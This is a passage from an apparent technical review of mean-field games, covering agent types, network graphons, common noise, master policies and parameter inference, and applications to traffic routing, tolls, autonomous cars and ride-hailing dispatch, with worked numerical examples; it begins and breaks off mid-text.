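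Firoozi, Kratsios and Yang (2025), in *Simultaneously Solving Infinitely Many LQ Mean Field Games In Hilbert Spaces*, prove guarantees for linear-quadratic games, including bounds on how many examples the network needs. *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* (2026) trains a network that takes the starting distribution and the cost functions and returns the equilibrium. This approach works best when each game has one equilibrium that changes gradually with the game's description. If a game has several equilibria, as with the two messaging apps, a network trained to minimize squared error could return an average of them that is not an equilibrium.

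### Describing every equilibrium

The two equations can miss equilibria because they assume that each agent has a single best velocity at every place and time. For example, if agents can only move at velocity $+1$ or $-1$, an equilibrium in some games requires them to switch between the two so quickly that they stay roughly where they are. No rule that picks one velocity for each place and time can achieve this.

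*Continuous-time mean field games* (2025) extends the linear program and dual behind MF-OMO to continuous time. Agents here minimize costs, so the dual program finds the largest lower bound on an agent's cost. The population's behavior is an equilibrium if it is feasible for the agent and its cost equals such a bound.

When noise affects every direction of movement and the model's coefficients vary regularly enough, this condition identifies all the equilibria. The lower bound has to equal the true value $\phi$ only where the population goes. Elsewhere it can lie below $\phi$, so the method can work even when the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has no smooth solution.

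## What if agents differ or a shock hits everyone?

The basic model assumes that all players face the same decision problem, that each responds to the whole crowd, and that the crowd follows a predictable path. Real populations often violate these assumptions. Commuters and lorry drivers value the same road differently, people catch diseases from their own contacts, and a storm slows all drivers at once. The mean-field approach extends to all these cases, but some guarantees become weaker and the algorithms need more computation.

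### Several types of agent

When a population has a few types of players, the model has one distribution for each type. Players of the same type share a policy, and at equilibrium each type's policy is a best response to the distributions of all types.

In the two-road example, suppose half the drivers live near road A, so its base payoff is 1.5 for them and 0.9 for the other half, with everything else unchanged. If a share $p$ of all drivers takes A, nearby drivers prefer A when $p$ is below 0.75, and distant drivers prefer it only when $p$ is below 0.45. At equilibrium all nearby drivers take A, all distant drivers take B, and $p$ is 0.5. A model that gave every driver the average base payoff for A, which is still 1.2, would wrongly predict that $p$ is 0.6.

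Handling different types of agent needs no new algorithm. Cui and Koeppl (2021) point out in *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* that a player's type can be part of the state. This gives an ordinary mean-field game with more states, and the usual guarantees apply if the enlarged game meets their conditions. The example with two types of driver is still weakly monotone, because base payoffs do not affect the monotonicity sum.

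Exploitability averages over the whole population, so it can be low even when agents of a rare type could gain a lot by changing strategy. Computing the possible gain for each type separately is safer.

### Position in a network

In a graphon game, agents occupy the nodes of a network and respond only to their neighbours. Let $\xi_{ij}$ be 1 if agents $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise. Instead of the mean field, agent $i$ faces

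$$G^i_t(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \xi_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}\{s^j_t = s\},$$

which is the fraction of the population that is in state $s$ and has a link to $i$.

As the network grows, a function called a graphon takes its place. Each agent has a label $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $W(\alpha,\beta)$ is the probability of a link between agents with labels $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\mu^\beta_t$ is the distribution of an agent with label $\beta$, agent $\alpha$ faces the weighted average

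$$G^\alpha_t(s) = \int_0^1 W(\alpha,\beta)\,\mu^\beta_t(s)\,d\beta.$$

For example, with $W(\alpha,\beta) = 1 - \max(\alpha,\beta)$, agent $\alpha$ is linked to a share $(1-\alpha^2)/2$ of the population. That is half the population for $\alpha = 0$, 37.5% for $\alpha = 0.5$, and nobody for $\alpha = 1$. If $W$ is constant, everyone faces the same crowd and the game is an ordinary mean-field game.

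An equilibrium now has one policy for each label. Cui and Koeppl prove that such an equilibrium exists if rewards, transition probabilities and $W$ all change at a bounded rate. The guarantee for finite networks is weaker than in the basic model. In a large enough network, all but a small share of agents can gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating, and both the share and $\epsilon$ shrink as the network grows. The theorem excludes some agents because a network of any size can contain a few with unusual neighbourhoods, which the graphon does not record.

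To compute an equilibrium, Cui and Koeppl divide the labels into classes, 100 in their epidemic example. They find a best response for each class by backward induction, move all the classes forward together, and repeat. This can cycle, as ordinary repeated best response can, so they used softmax policies in the epidemic example. There, people with more links took more precautions but still caught the disease more often. In a game where firms invest in quality and compete with neighbouring firms, the iteration converged without this smoothing.

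They also simulated random networks of up to 100 agents. The largest gap between any agent's average payoff and the mean-field prediction shrank as the networks grew. This result supports the mean-field approximation of payoffs, but the simulations did not measure how much an agent could gain by deviating.

Graphons do not work for sparse networks. If everyone has ten contacts however large the city is, the probability of a link between two people is about $10/N$, so $W$ is zero everywhere in the limit. Ten contacts are also too few for random variation to average out. If 20% of the population is infected, the infected share among a person's contacts typically differs from 20% by about 13 percentage points. Many social networks are sparse in this sense. Yang cites 2024 work by Fabian and colleagues that uses a different limit for them, called a graphex.

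### One large player among many small ones

A regulator or a dominant firm has too much influence to be treated as a negligible member of the population. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) models one major player, whose state and actions affect everyone, alongside many minor players. The major player's moves can be random, which makes the mean field random too. A minor player's policy therefore depends on its own state, the major player's state and the current mean field.

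In an equilibrium, the minor players' policy must be a best response for a single minor player, who cannot change the mean field. The major player's policy must also be optimal, taking into account that its actions move the whole population.

The solution of the major–minor model is a Nash equilibrium. It differs from a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the large player commits first. Suppose a company owns road A and charges a toll of at most 1. If it announces the toll before drivers choose, it earns the most by charging 0.6. Then 30% of drivers take A, and revenue is 0.18 per driver in the population. If the company and the drivers choose at the same time, the company takes the drivers' choices as given and charges the maximum of 1. Only 10% of drivers then take A, and revenue is 0.1 per driver.

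Cui and colleagues prove that a major–minor equilibrium is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, with $\epsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. The theorem assumes that rewards, transitions and policies all change at a bounded rate as the crowd changes. It does not show that an equilibrium exists, which is difficult to prove when policies depend on a random mean field.

The algorithm runs fictitious play on a grid of possible mean fields, because backward induction needs a value for every distribution that might arise. Even ten states with shares rounded to the nearest tenth give 92,378 distributions. The convergence analysis assumes that the major player's action does not affect how minor players move. The method also learned equilibria in three test problems that did not meet all the assumptions.

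### Common noise

Common noise is a random shock that affects the whole population at once. In Cui and colleagues' model, it is a major player that makes no decisions, so the $1/\sqrt N$ guarantee also covers it.

Suppose the base payoff of road A is 1.2 on dry days and 1.0 on icy days, and half of all days are icy. The two roads have equal payoffs when $2p$ equals A's base payoff, so the equilibrium $p$ is 0.6 on dry days and 0.5 on icy days. If drivers keep $p$ at 0.6 on an icy day, the payoff is 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. A driver who follows the fixed policy then gets 0.48 on average, while one who takes B gets 0.60.

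No other fixed policy solves the problem. At $p = 0.55$, each road has an average payoff of 0.55 over the year, so a driver who never checks the weather has no reason to change. But A's payoff is 0.65 on dry days and 0.45 on icy days, so a driver who takes A on dry days and B on icy ones gets 0.60 on average. Once everyone checks the weather, this advantage disappears and the average payoff is again 0.55.

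In a game with one decision, agents only need to see the shock, but in a longer game past shocks also matter because they determine how the population is distributed now. A policy could take the whole history of shocks as input, but with two possible shocks per step there are about a billion histories after 30 steps. The current distribution is a much shorter summary of that history.

Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025) explain in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* that the convergence argument for mirror descent still applies if the game is monotone for every value of the shock. The two-road example meets this condition because the shock changes only a base payoff.

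### Policies that respond to the current crowd

A policy $\pi(a \mid s,\mu)$ that takes the current distribution as input also works when nobody knows in advance where the crowd will start. In a game where people on a line want to spread out, someone in the middle should go right if the crowd starts on the left, and left if it starts on the right. An ordinary equilibrium policy suits only one of these starting distributions. *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (Perrin, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) defines a master policy as one that gives an equilibrium from every starting distribution.

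A master policy provably exists if the game has exactly one equilibrium flow from each starting distribution. The current distribution then determines the crowd's future, so a player needs no other information about the crowd. With several equilibria, the same distribution could lead to different futures.

Since there are infinitely many distributions, a neural network has to generalise from a sample. Perrin and colleagues train it with a version of fictitious play:

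1. Choose a few starting distributions, such as four bell-shaped crowds on a line of 32 positions.
2. Train one network to respond to the average population paths from all of these starts. Its inputs are the player's state and the current distribution.
3. Simulate the population from each start under the new policy, update the average paths, and return to step 2.

Every round includes all the starting distributions because a network trained on them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. The network also trains on many more than four distributions, since the population's distribution changes along each path.

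In a beach-bar game with 256 cells, the master policy outperformed policies computed for a different starting distribution. It also outperformed a network trained the same way but given no information about the population distribution, so varied training data alone does not explain its success. In a game where agents spread out along a line, even random play did well from randomly generated starting distributions, so those tests are less informative.

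Wu and colleagues use mirror descent instead. A single network holds the running total, as in the Munchausen method, so they don't need to store past policies. They trained on five starting distributions and measured exploitability on five new ones after 200 rounds. In two of the games, players spread out over a grid, with one open room in one game and four connected rooms in the other.

| Method | Sees the crowd? | Spreading out (two games) | Beach bar | Staying near the average position |
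|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | yes | 78.2 and 60.0 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Mirror descent | no | 163.4 and 159.7 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | yes | 84.8 and 72.7 | 40.1 | 22.8 |
| Fictitious play | no | 135.3 and 146.5 | 83.2 | 0 |

Letting players see the crowd reduced the exploitability of mirror descent by 52% to 64% in the first three games, but the policies were still far from equilibrium. A player could still gain 60 to 78 by changing strategy, which is large given that an evenly spread crowd on an open grid of 121 cells would give each player about 4.8 per step, or 144 over 30 steps. Exploitability was much lower on the training distributions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and too little training data.

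In the fourth game, policies did better without the population distribution as an input. The penalty for moving is small in that game, so everyone can go to the same fixed place wherever they start, and nobody gains by leaving the group. The distribution was therefore unnecessary, and including it made learning harder.

More varied training requires a larger network. With 30 starting distributions, a network with two layers of 64 units struggled to converge, so Wu and colleagues switched to layers of 256 units. They also tested adding new players in the middle of the game. A crowd of 500 still spread out evenly after 200 newcomers joined, but not after 2,500 did. Little time remained, and the network had trained only on crowds that start together and then disperse.

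The evidence on common noise is thinner. Wu and colleagues tested a beach bar that can close halfway through the game and a game in which a current pushes everyone along a line. In the second, fictitious play and mirror descent converged equally fast. The current followed one of only two preset patterns, so the experiment does not show how a trained policy performs under new shocks.

### Inferring an unknown game

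All these methods need the game or a simulator of it, but an outside observer may see only how the population moves, without knowing its rewards or the shocks. *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) estimates the unknown parameters $\theta$ of such a game from population data.

Sometimes the data cannot settle the question. Suppose congestion on both roads has strength $c$, so that A pays $b - cp$ and B pays $1 - c(1-p)$. The equilibrium share on A is

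$$p = \frac12 + \frac{b-1}{2c}.$$

The share of drivers on A is 0.6 with $b = 1.2$ and $c = 1$, and also with $b = 1.4$ and $c = 2$. An observer who always sees 60% of drivers on A therefore cannot tell the two games apart. This matters for policy because a toll of 0.1 on A would lower its share to 0.55 in the first game and 0.575 in the second.

When the parameters do affect the data, Bayes' rule gives their probabilities after $n$ observed population paths $x^1,\dots,x^n$:

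$$q(\theta \mid x^1,\dots,x^n) \;\propto\; q(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n \Gamma_\theta(x^i).$$

Here $q(\theta)$ is the prior and $\Gamma_\theta(x)$ is the likelihood of path $x$ at the equilibrium of the game with parameters $\theta$. Shocks make the path random, so a single equilibrium can produce many paths. A direct calculation would require solving a new game for every candidate $\theta$.

Lambrecht and Laurière solve one larger game instead, in which $\theta$ is drawn at random once at the start and every player sees it. An equilibrium policy takes $\theta$ as an input, so it contains the equilibrium policies for essentially all parameter values. They simulate many population paths under this policy, train a normalizing flow on them to estimate $\Gamma_\theta$, and then apply Bayes' rule. The method assumes that each parameter value gives only one equilibrium distribution of population paths.

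In a beach-bar game, it accurately recovered an unknown reward parameter from 100 observed paths, even when the data covered only five of the 20 time steps. In another game, on a 3-by-3 grid, it estimated ten unknowns from a single path, namely the attractiveness of each cell and the players' dislike of crowds. It outperformed an inverse reinforcement learning method, which infers rewards from behaviour, even though that method also had data on players' actions. However, the comparison favours the new method because the other was not designed for common noise.

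Lambrecht and Laurière also applied the method to French electricity data, modeling the producers as players and electricity demand as the common noise. They describe the model as deliberately stylised and do not claim it predicts the market.

### Agents that do not move in step

In Yang's model of populations with idle agents, $B$ of the $N$ agents act at each step and the others move with probabilities $P^{\text{idle}}$, so the distribution changes according to

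$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s)\Bigl[\tfrac{B}{N}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s,\mu_t)\,P(s' \mid s,a,\mu_t) + \bigl(1-\tfrac{B}{N}\bigr)P^{\text{idle}}(s' \mid s,\mu_t)\Bigr].$$

When $B = N$, this is the usual rule. The policy again takes the current distribution as input, and the algorithm alternates between simulating the population and improving the policy against the simulated path.

Yang's uniqueness theorem has very demanding conditions. The monotonicity effect must exceed the combined rate at which values change with the population and with the resulting change in policy. But that rate also limits how strong the effect can be, at least when two population paths do not drift apart, so it is unclear which games meet the conditions. The experiments are more informative than the theorem.

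In one experiment, 100 agents each chose one of five resources. The reward was the resource's base value, from 0.5 to 1.5, minus the squared share of agents on it. The average reward stayed between 1.109 and 1.158 whether one agent or all 100 acted at each step. Agents who took the best resource at that moment got 1.107 when they arrived one at a time, but 0.5 when they all chose at once and crowded onto the same resource.

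These averages do not show that the learned policy is an equilibrium. If 62.5% of agents choose the best resource and the rest choose the next best, everyone gets 1.109 and nobody can gain by switching. A planner could raise the average to 1.170 by sending about a fifth of the agents to the third-best resource. An average above 1.109 is therefore good for the population, but it suggests that some agents could gain by deviating.

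In Yang's other experiment, agents repeatedly queue for servers, and the most attractive server slows down sharply when its queue is too long. With 50 agents, the learned policy earned 8.29 per agent, compared with 6.38 for agents who looked only at current queues. The advantage fell to about 10% with 150 agents, because server capacities grew with the population and even the short-sighted agents rarely overloaded the most attractive server.

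## What has the approach shown for traffic and congestion?

In 1952, half a century before mean-field games were named, John Wardrop proposed that drivers settle into an equilibrium of this kind, in which every route in use between the same two places takes equally long and no unused route is faster. The 60–40 split in the two-road example has the same property, with payoffs in place of travel times.

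In the static version of the problem, a share $x_\ell$ of the traffic uses each link $\ell$ of the road network, and crossing the link takes a time $c_\ell(x_\ell)$. Martin Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that the equilibrium shares minimise

$$\sum_\ell \int_0^{x_\ell} c_\ell(y)\,dy.$$

This objective is a potential in the sense of the earlier sections, with costs instead of rewards. It began a long tradition of solving traffic equilibria as optimisation problems, which Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) review in *Markov Population Potential Game*. If travel times rise with traffic, the objective is convex, so computers can solve large static networks quickly. The objective differs from the total travel time, $\sum_\ell x_\ell\,c_\ell(x_\ell)$, which a planner would minimise.

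The link between mean-field games and Wardrop equilibrium is exact in some models. *First-order mean-field games on networks and Wardrop equilibrium* (Al Saleh, Bakaryan and colleagues, 2022) considers players who move through a network without random noise and whose overall flow is steady. It turns the mean-field game into a Wardrop problem and proves that the game's solution is the Wardrop equilibrium of that problem.

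### What selfish routing costs

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. One road always takes 1 hour, and the other takes $x$ hours if a share $x$ of drivers uses it. The second road is faster unless everyone is on it, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and spends 1 hour. A planner would minimise the average time, $x^2 + (1-x)$, by sending half the drivers each way. The average is then 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

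The loss grows if travel time rises more steeply as a road fills. If the second road takes $x^4$ hours, everyone still uses it at equilibrium and spends 1 hour. The planner would put 67% of drivers on it, for an average trip of 0.465 hours, so the price of anarchy would be 2.15.

In Braess's paradox, adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose drivers travel from A to D through either B or C. The links A–B and C–D take $1 + x$, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers using the link, and the links A–C and B–D always take 2. Half the drivers use each route, and the journey takes 3.5. If a new link from B to C always takes 0.25, the route A–B–C–D is at first faster because it avoids both slow links, but it uses both links that can congest. At the new equilibrium, half the drivers take it and a quarter take each of the old routes. A–B and C–D then each carry 75% of the drivers, and all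 three routes take 3.75.

| Network | Time at equilibrium | Best average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou, second road takes $x$ | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Pigou, second road takes $x^4$ | 1 | 0.465 | 2.15 |
| Braess, with the extra link | 3.75 | 3.5 | 1.07 |

In the static Braess network, the best plan leaves the new link empty.

### Prediction and tolls

An equilibrium solver predicts what drivers will do when an authority opens a road, closes one or charges for it. It is not suited to finding the plan that minimises total travel time. In Pigou's two-road example, it returns the outcome in which everyone crowds onto one road. Minimising total travel time is a better goal for a fleet under one operator, which the next section covers.

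To choose a toll, the authority runs the solver for each candidate and computes the average travel time at the resulting equilibrium. On Pigou's roads, a toll worth $h$ hours on the second road leaves a share $1-h$ of drivers there. Tolls of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 hours give average travel times of 0.81, 0.75 and 0.81 hours, so the best toll is 0.5. The drivers as a group benefit only if they get the revenue back, because each driver's travel time and toll still add up to 1 hour.

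A solver used to compare tolls must be fast, because each candidate toll requires computing a new equilibrium, and its errors must be smaller than the differences in outcome between tolls.

### Routes chosen over time

Static models cannot represent a queue that builds up at eight o'clock and clears by nine. Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, model routing as a game over time. A driver's state has three parts: the current link, the waiting time left before leaving it, and the destination. When the waiting time reaches zero, the driver picks the next link. The new waiting time then depends on the share $m$ of all vehicles on that link, typically through the formula

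$$c_\ell(m) = t_\ell\left(1 + \alpha\left(\frac{m}{k_\ell}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $t_\ell$ is the travel time on the empty link and $k_\ell$ is its capacity. With the customary values $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 4$, a link at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one, and a link at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long. Each driver minimises total travel time.

Earlier mean-field models of routing usually moved every player one link per step and added a penalty for crowded links. A player's travel time could therefore differ from the cost the player minimised, which made the results hard for engineers to interpret. Cabannes and colleagues avoid this by letting congestion delay the vehicles. They prove that an equilibrium exists if travel costs vary continuously with the policies, and that at a mean-field equilibrium all drivers with the same origin, destination and departure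 time have the same travel time, which is Wardrop's condition over time.

Accounting for when drivers reach each link can change the predicted effect of a toll. If nobody uses the extra link in the Braess network and one driver tries it, the journey in the static model takes 3.25 instead of 3.5, a saving of 0.25. In the dynamic model, the driver reaches the link C–D at time 1.75, before the drivers who came directly from A to C, so the link is empty and the driver arrives at time 2.75, a saving of 0.75. A toll of 0.25 would therefore keep the extra link empty in the static model but not in the dynamic one.

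In these more realistic models, the crowd affects how travelers move, so the uniqueness theorem for monotone games does not apply, and neither do the convergence proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent. Beckmann's approach also fails because it relies on the game having a potential. Liu and colleagues derive two conditions, one on rewards and one on movement, under which a game over time still has a potential. They find that transport problems often meet the reward condition but generally not the movement condition.

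If only the condition on rewards holds, optimising the same objective still gives an approximate equilibrium, in which the values of any two actions that people use differ by at most some $\epsilon$. This definition compares only actions in use, while Wardrop's condition also requires that no unused route is faster. Liu and colleagues give bounds on $\epsilon$ both before and after solving. On an artificial family of games, their gradient method converged more steadily and ended closer to equilibrium than averaging best responses, a common method in transport research.

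### From two roads to Sioux Falls

Cabannes and colleagues computed mean-field equilibria with online mirror descent, then measured how much travel time drivers in a finite population could save, on average, by deviating. This quantity, the average deviation incentive, is the $N$-player counterpart of exploitability.

On a version of Pigou's network, one road takes 2 and the other takes $1 + 2x$, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it, so drivers split evenly at equilibrium. The mean-field policy was almost a Nash equilibrium with more than 20 drivers. This is consistent with a direct calculation, in which a driver who switches from that policy to always taking the constant road saves $1/(2N)$ on average, or 0.025 with 20 drivers, on a journey of about 2. Cabannes and colleagues also derive a formula for the average saving when the driver chooses after seeing how many others took each road.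 This saving is 0.09 with 20 drivers and falls only as $1/\sqrt N$.

On the Braess network with more than 30 drivers, the policy was close to equilibrium, and a driver could save about 0.05 on a journey of 3.75 by deviating from it. In a larger version with 250 vehicles, two destinations and three departure times, vehicles that left together for the same destination arrived together, as the theorem requires.

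The largest test used a simplified road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard benchmark with 76 links. All 14,000 vehicles left at time zero, half travelling from one corner of the network to another and half travelling the opposite way. The links and their congestion functions came from public data, which has no departure times, so Cabannes and colleagues made up the demand.

After 100 rounds of mirror descent, a driver could still save 1.55 on a journey of about 27.5, or nearly 6%. Some vehicles arrived clearly later than others that had left the same place at the same time, so the policy was not an equilibrium. One possible reason is the step size, which was 1 for the first 30 rounds, 0.1 for the next 30 and 0.01 for the last 40. The last 40 rounds combined had less weight than a single early round, so the policy may have stopped changing before it converged.

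In the Braess example, the extra link lengthens journeys by 7%, so a solver with a 6% error could not reliably show whether closing a link helps.

The size of the state space matters more to the difficulty of this test than the number of vehicles, which only sets the scale of the congestion functions in the mean-field game. The computation would be the same for 14 million vehicles. With 76 links, 100 possible waiting times and two destinations, a driver can be in about 15,000 states, roughly one per vehicle. Allowing trips to all 24 nodes of the network would multiply that by 12.

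Cabannes and colleagues could not compute the deviation incentive in the 14,000-player Sioux Falls game because it has too many players, so they measured the error only in the mean-field game. In the model, unlike in real traffic, a full link also does not block the links leading into it, and a car can leave a link before one that entered earlier.

### How much time the mean field saves

Guo and Laurière timed the two approaches on a Braess network with a fixed deadline. They solved the finite game with counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm best known from poker that tracks how much better each alternative would have been at every decision. They used mirror descent for the mean-field game. They ran each method for 20 updates and repeated each run three times for populations from 2 to 50.

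With 50 players, the finite-player method took about 120 seconds and the mean-field method took 0.076 seconds, making the mean-field method nearly 1,600 times faster. The time per update grew strongly with the number of players for the finite-player method but stayed roughly constant for the mean-field method. Cabannes and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with ten updates.

The comparison gives both methods the same number of updates but does not match their accuracy. It therefore shows that an update of the mean-field method takes far less computing time, but not how long either method needs to reach a given exploitability. The game also changes as players are added, because the capacity of the links stays at 4 vehicles. If 25 of 50 drivers enter a link that can congest, crossing it takes 7.25 times as long as when it is empty, and some drivers miss the deadline. With 50 drivers,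 the network is so overloaded that it no longer resembles the one for which the mean-field policy was known to be accurate.

### When to leave home

*Departure Time Choice Models in Urban Transportation Systems* (Ameli, Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues, 2021) treats commuters' choice of when to travel as a mean-field game. Each traveller picks a departure time to minimise journey time plus a penalty for arriving early or late. In the paper's main application, a minute of lateness counts as much as about two minutes of travel, and a minute of earliness as much as about half a minute.

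The model treats the whole road network as a single pool without routes. Everyone drives at the same speed at any given moment, and that speed falls as more vehicles are on the road. Transport researchers call this a bathtub model. To find the equilibrium, the algorithm repeatedly simulates the morning and reschedules the travellers with the highest costs. In round $k$ it reschedules a share $1/k$ of all travellers, which resembles the shrinking steps of fictitious play.

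On a standard test case, the method needed 259 rounds, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method. Each round took about 3.5 times as long, so total computing time fell by 54%. The final solution was also slightly closer to equilibrium, with a relative error 5.6% lower.

Ameli and colleagues then applied the model to the north of Lyon, an area of 25 square kilometres with 3,383 road links. They used a published set of 62,450 morning trips, which Krug, Burianne and Leclercq had calibrated in 2019 to represent realistic traffic conditions. Only the 11,235 travellers whose trips begin and end inside the area could change their departure time, and the other 82% kept their original schedule. The algorithm settled after 56 rounds.

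In the computed equilibrium, fewer cars are on the roads at once than in the calibrated traffic, and total travel time is lower. Ameli and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it would be one if somebody could persuade commuters to follow the new schedule. But the model predicts commuters' behaviour poorly, since its travellers spread out their trips more than real ones do. The preferences assumed for travellers may be wrong, because they come from an earlier theoretical study and not from Lyon commuters. Real commuters may also not be at equilibrium. Ameli and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Iryo that departure-time equilibria are unstable when travellers gradually shift towards the times that currently work best.

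### Cars that choose their own speed

Mean-field games have also served as a design for autonomous cars. Huang, Di and colleagues (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Autonomous Vehicles Velocity Control*, study cars on a ring road, each of which plans its speed over a fixed period to minimise its own driving cost. With speed $u$ and density $\rho$ measured as fractions of their maximum values, one version of the cost per unit of time is

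$$\tfrac12 u^2 - u + u\rho.$$

The first term represents energy use, the second rewards speed, and the third penalises driving fast in dense traffic. A car that ignores the future chooses $u = 1 - \rho$, a classical formula for how human drivers slow down as traffic thickens. A car that plans ahead chooses $u = 1 - \rho - V_x$, where $V_x$ is the rate at which the remaining cost rises with position along the road. If the density is 0.3 and a jam ahead makes $V_x$ equal to 0.2, the planning car drives at 0.5, while the short-sighted one drives at 0.7 and joins the jam sooner.

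Huang and colleagues prove that the standard model of human traffic is the limit of this game as the planning period shrinks to zero. This gives the older model an interpretation in terms of drivers' incentives and allows a clean comparison between the two kinds of driver.

In the simulation, cars start bunched in one part of the ring, with density near the maximum there and close to zero elsewhere. With human-like driving, a shock wave forms, an abrupt front where fast cars catch up with slow ones. It weakens but lasts until the end of the simulation. With planning cars, the jam dissolves smoothly, and traffic is uniform by the time a car at full speed would have completed one lap. In a second version, where the penalty for density does not depend on speed, reaching uniform traffic takes about twice as long.

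Alternating between the value equation and the population equation converges only for short planning periods, so Huang and colleagues solve both at once with Newton's method. They first solve the game on a coarse grid and use the result as the starting guess for finer ones.

They also tested the mean-field speeds in finite populations of 21 to 101 cars. Each car drove at the mean-field speed for its position, and a separate calculation found the best speed it could have chosen instead. The average and largest gains from switching to that speed both shrank as the number of cars grew. Theory guarantees that the gain goes to zero for the second cost function, which gives a potential game, but the evidence for the first is only numerical.

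The model is far from ready to control cars on real roads. It assumes a single lane where every car is autonomous, has the same cost function, has data on the traffic density along the whole ring and can change speed instantly. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles* (2025) puts one controlled car among 17 others with different driving styles on a simulated three-lane motorway 1.5 kilometres long, and also uses recorded trajectories from Interstate 80 in California. The recorded drivers behave realistically but cannot react to the car under test, so the recordings cannot show whether the mean-field controller correctly anticipates how other drivers would respond to it.

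### Fitting the game to observed traffic

Every model so far needs parameters that nobody observes directly, such as how much drivers dislike delay. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (Thöni, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to real-world use and estimates the parameters from population flows alone. A neural network proposes the parameters, a solver computes the resulting equilibrium, and training adjusts the network until the equilibrium flow matches the observed one. The parameters may vary over time and with the state of the crowd.

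The difficult step is working out how the equilibrium changes when a parameter does. Let $\Xi(\mu,\gamma)$ be one round of best response and population update with parameters $\gamma$. The equilibrium $\bar\mu$ satisfies $\bar\mu = \Xi(\bar\mu,\gamma)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial\bar\mu}{\partial\gamma} = \left(I - \frac{\partial\Xi}{\partial\mu}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Xi}{\partial\gamma}.$$

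In the two-road example with softmax at temperature 1, raising road A's base payoff by 0.1 would attract 2.5 percentage points more drivers if they ignored the extra traffic. Crowding drives some of them away, which makes the factor in brackets about 1.5, so the equilibrium share rises by only 1.7 points. The formula uses only the final equilibrium, so the computer doesn't have to store every round of the solver. The supporting theory assumes that the round map is a contraction, which can fail under strong congestion, as in the undamped two-road iteration at low temperature.

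Thöni and colleagues tested the method on four systems, from synthetic games to real urban mobility data. It fitted the flows better than a model of population movement that does not assume anyone optimises. This is the most direct evidence so far that the game structure helps describe real movement in cities.

A good fit to past flows is weaker evidence for a model than a correct prediction of how people respond to a change. As the earlier two-road example showed, games with different congestion strengths can produce the same 60–40 split but predict different responses to the same toll. A stronger test would use data collected before a real toll or road closure to forecast its effects, then compare the forecast with what happened. None of these studies does this. The routing studies use only simulated networks, the departure-time study only computes an equilibrium for calibrated demand,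 and the work on autonomous cars uses only simulation and recorded trajectories.

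## What has the approach shown for dispatch and shared capacity?

The right mean-field model for a ride-hailing service such as Uber, Lyft or China's DiDi depends on who decides where the cars go. A company that can send every car wherever it likes faces a mean-field control problem, because it can choose one policy for the whole fleet. Drivers who pick their own areas play a mean-field game.

*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all vehicles are alike and follow every instruction. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) models drivers who each decide after every trip whether to wait nearby for the next passenger or drive empty to another region.

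### Two zones

Suppose 100 drivers work in a city with two zones. Each zone has 100 ride requests an hour, and a trip pays the driver 24 downtown and 16 in the suburb. If $n$ drivers work in a zone, they complete

$$\frac{100\,n}{n+50}$$

trips an hour between them. A driver who is almost alone completes about two trips an hour. Fifty drivers complete one each, and however many more arrive, the total never exceeds 100.

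With $n$ drivers downtown, a driver there earns $2400/(n+50)$ an hour and a driver in the suburb earns $1600/(150-n)$. These rates are equal at $n = 70$, where everyone earns 20 an hour. This is the equilibrium if moving costs nothing.

A company that wants the highest total fares would send only 60 drivers downtown, fewer than at equilibrium, because drivers take trips from one another. At equilibrium, one more driver earns 20 in either place but adds only about 8.3 to total fares downtown, compared with 12.5 in the suburb. Sending 60 drivers downtown raises total fares by 1%, from 2,000 to 2,020 an hour, and trips by 3%, from 95.8 to 99.0.

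The company can close this gap through pay, without ordering drivers where to go. With 60 drivers downtown, a driver there earns 21.8 an hour and one in the suburb earns 17.8, so a bonus of 4 an hour for working in the suburb makes this split an equilibrium. The company could also set drivers' pay separately from fares, so that a downtown trip pays about 22% more than a suburban one instead of 50% more.

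Moving usually costs time and fuel. Suppose 50 drivers start in each zone and moving costs 6. The first driver to leave the suburb raises their earnings from 16 to about 24, which more than covers the cost. Drivers keep moving until the gap in earnings equals the cost, which happens with about 55 drivers downtown. If moving cost more than 8, nobody would move. In general, two zones are in equilibrium if the gap in earnings is no larger than the cost of moving, and exactly equal to it if anyone moves. The company would move nobody here, because the first move adds only 4 to total fares and costs 6.

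### Queues of drivers and passengers

The model of Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis replaces the simple formula for trips with a description of how matching works. A driver serving region $i$ spends time waiting for a match, driving to the passenger, and making the trip. Let $x_i$ be the rate at which drivers become available in region $i$, and $T_i(x_i)$ the average total time for these three stages. The number of drivers serving the region is then $x_i\,T_i(x_i)$. Drivers earn money only while carrying a passenger, and each one wants the highest average earnings per minute.

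The equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising

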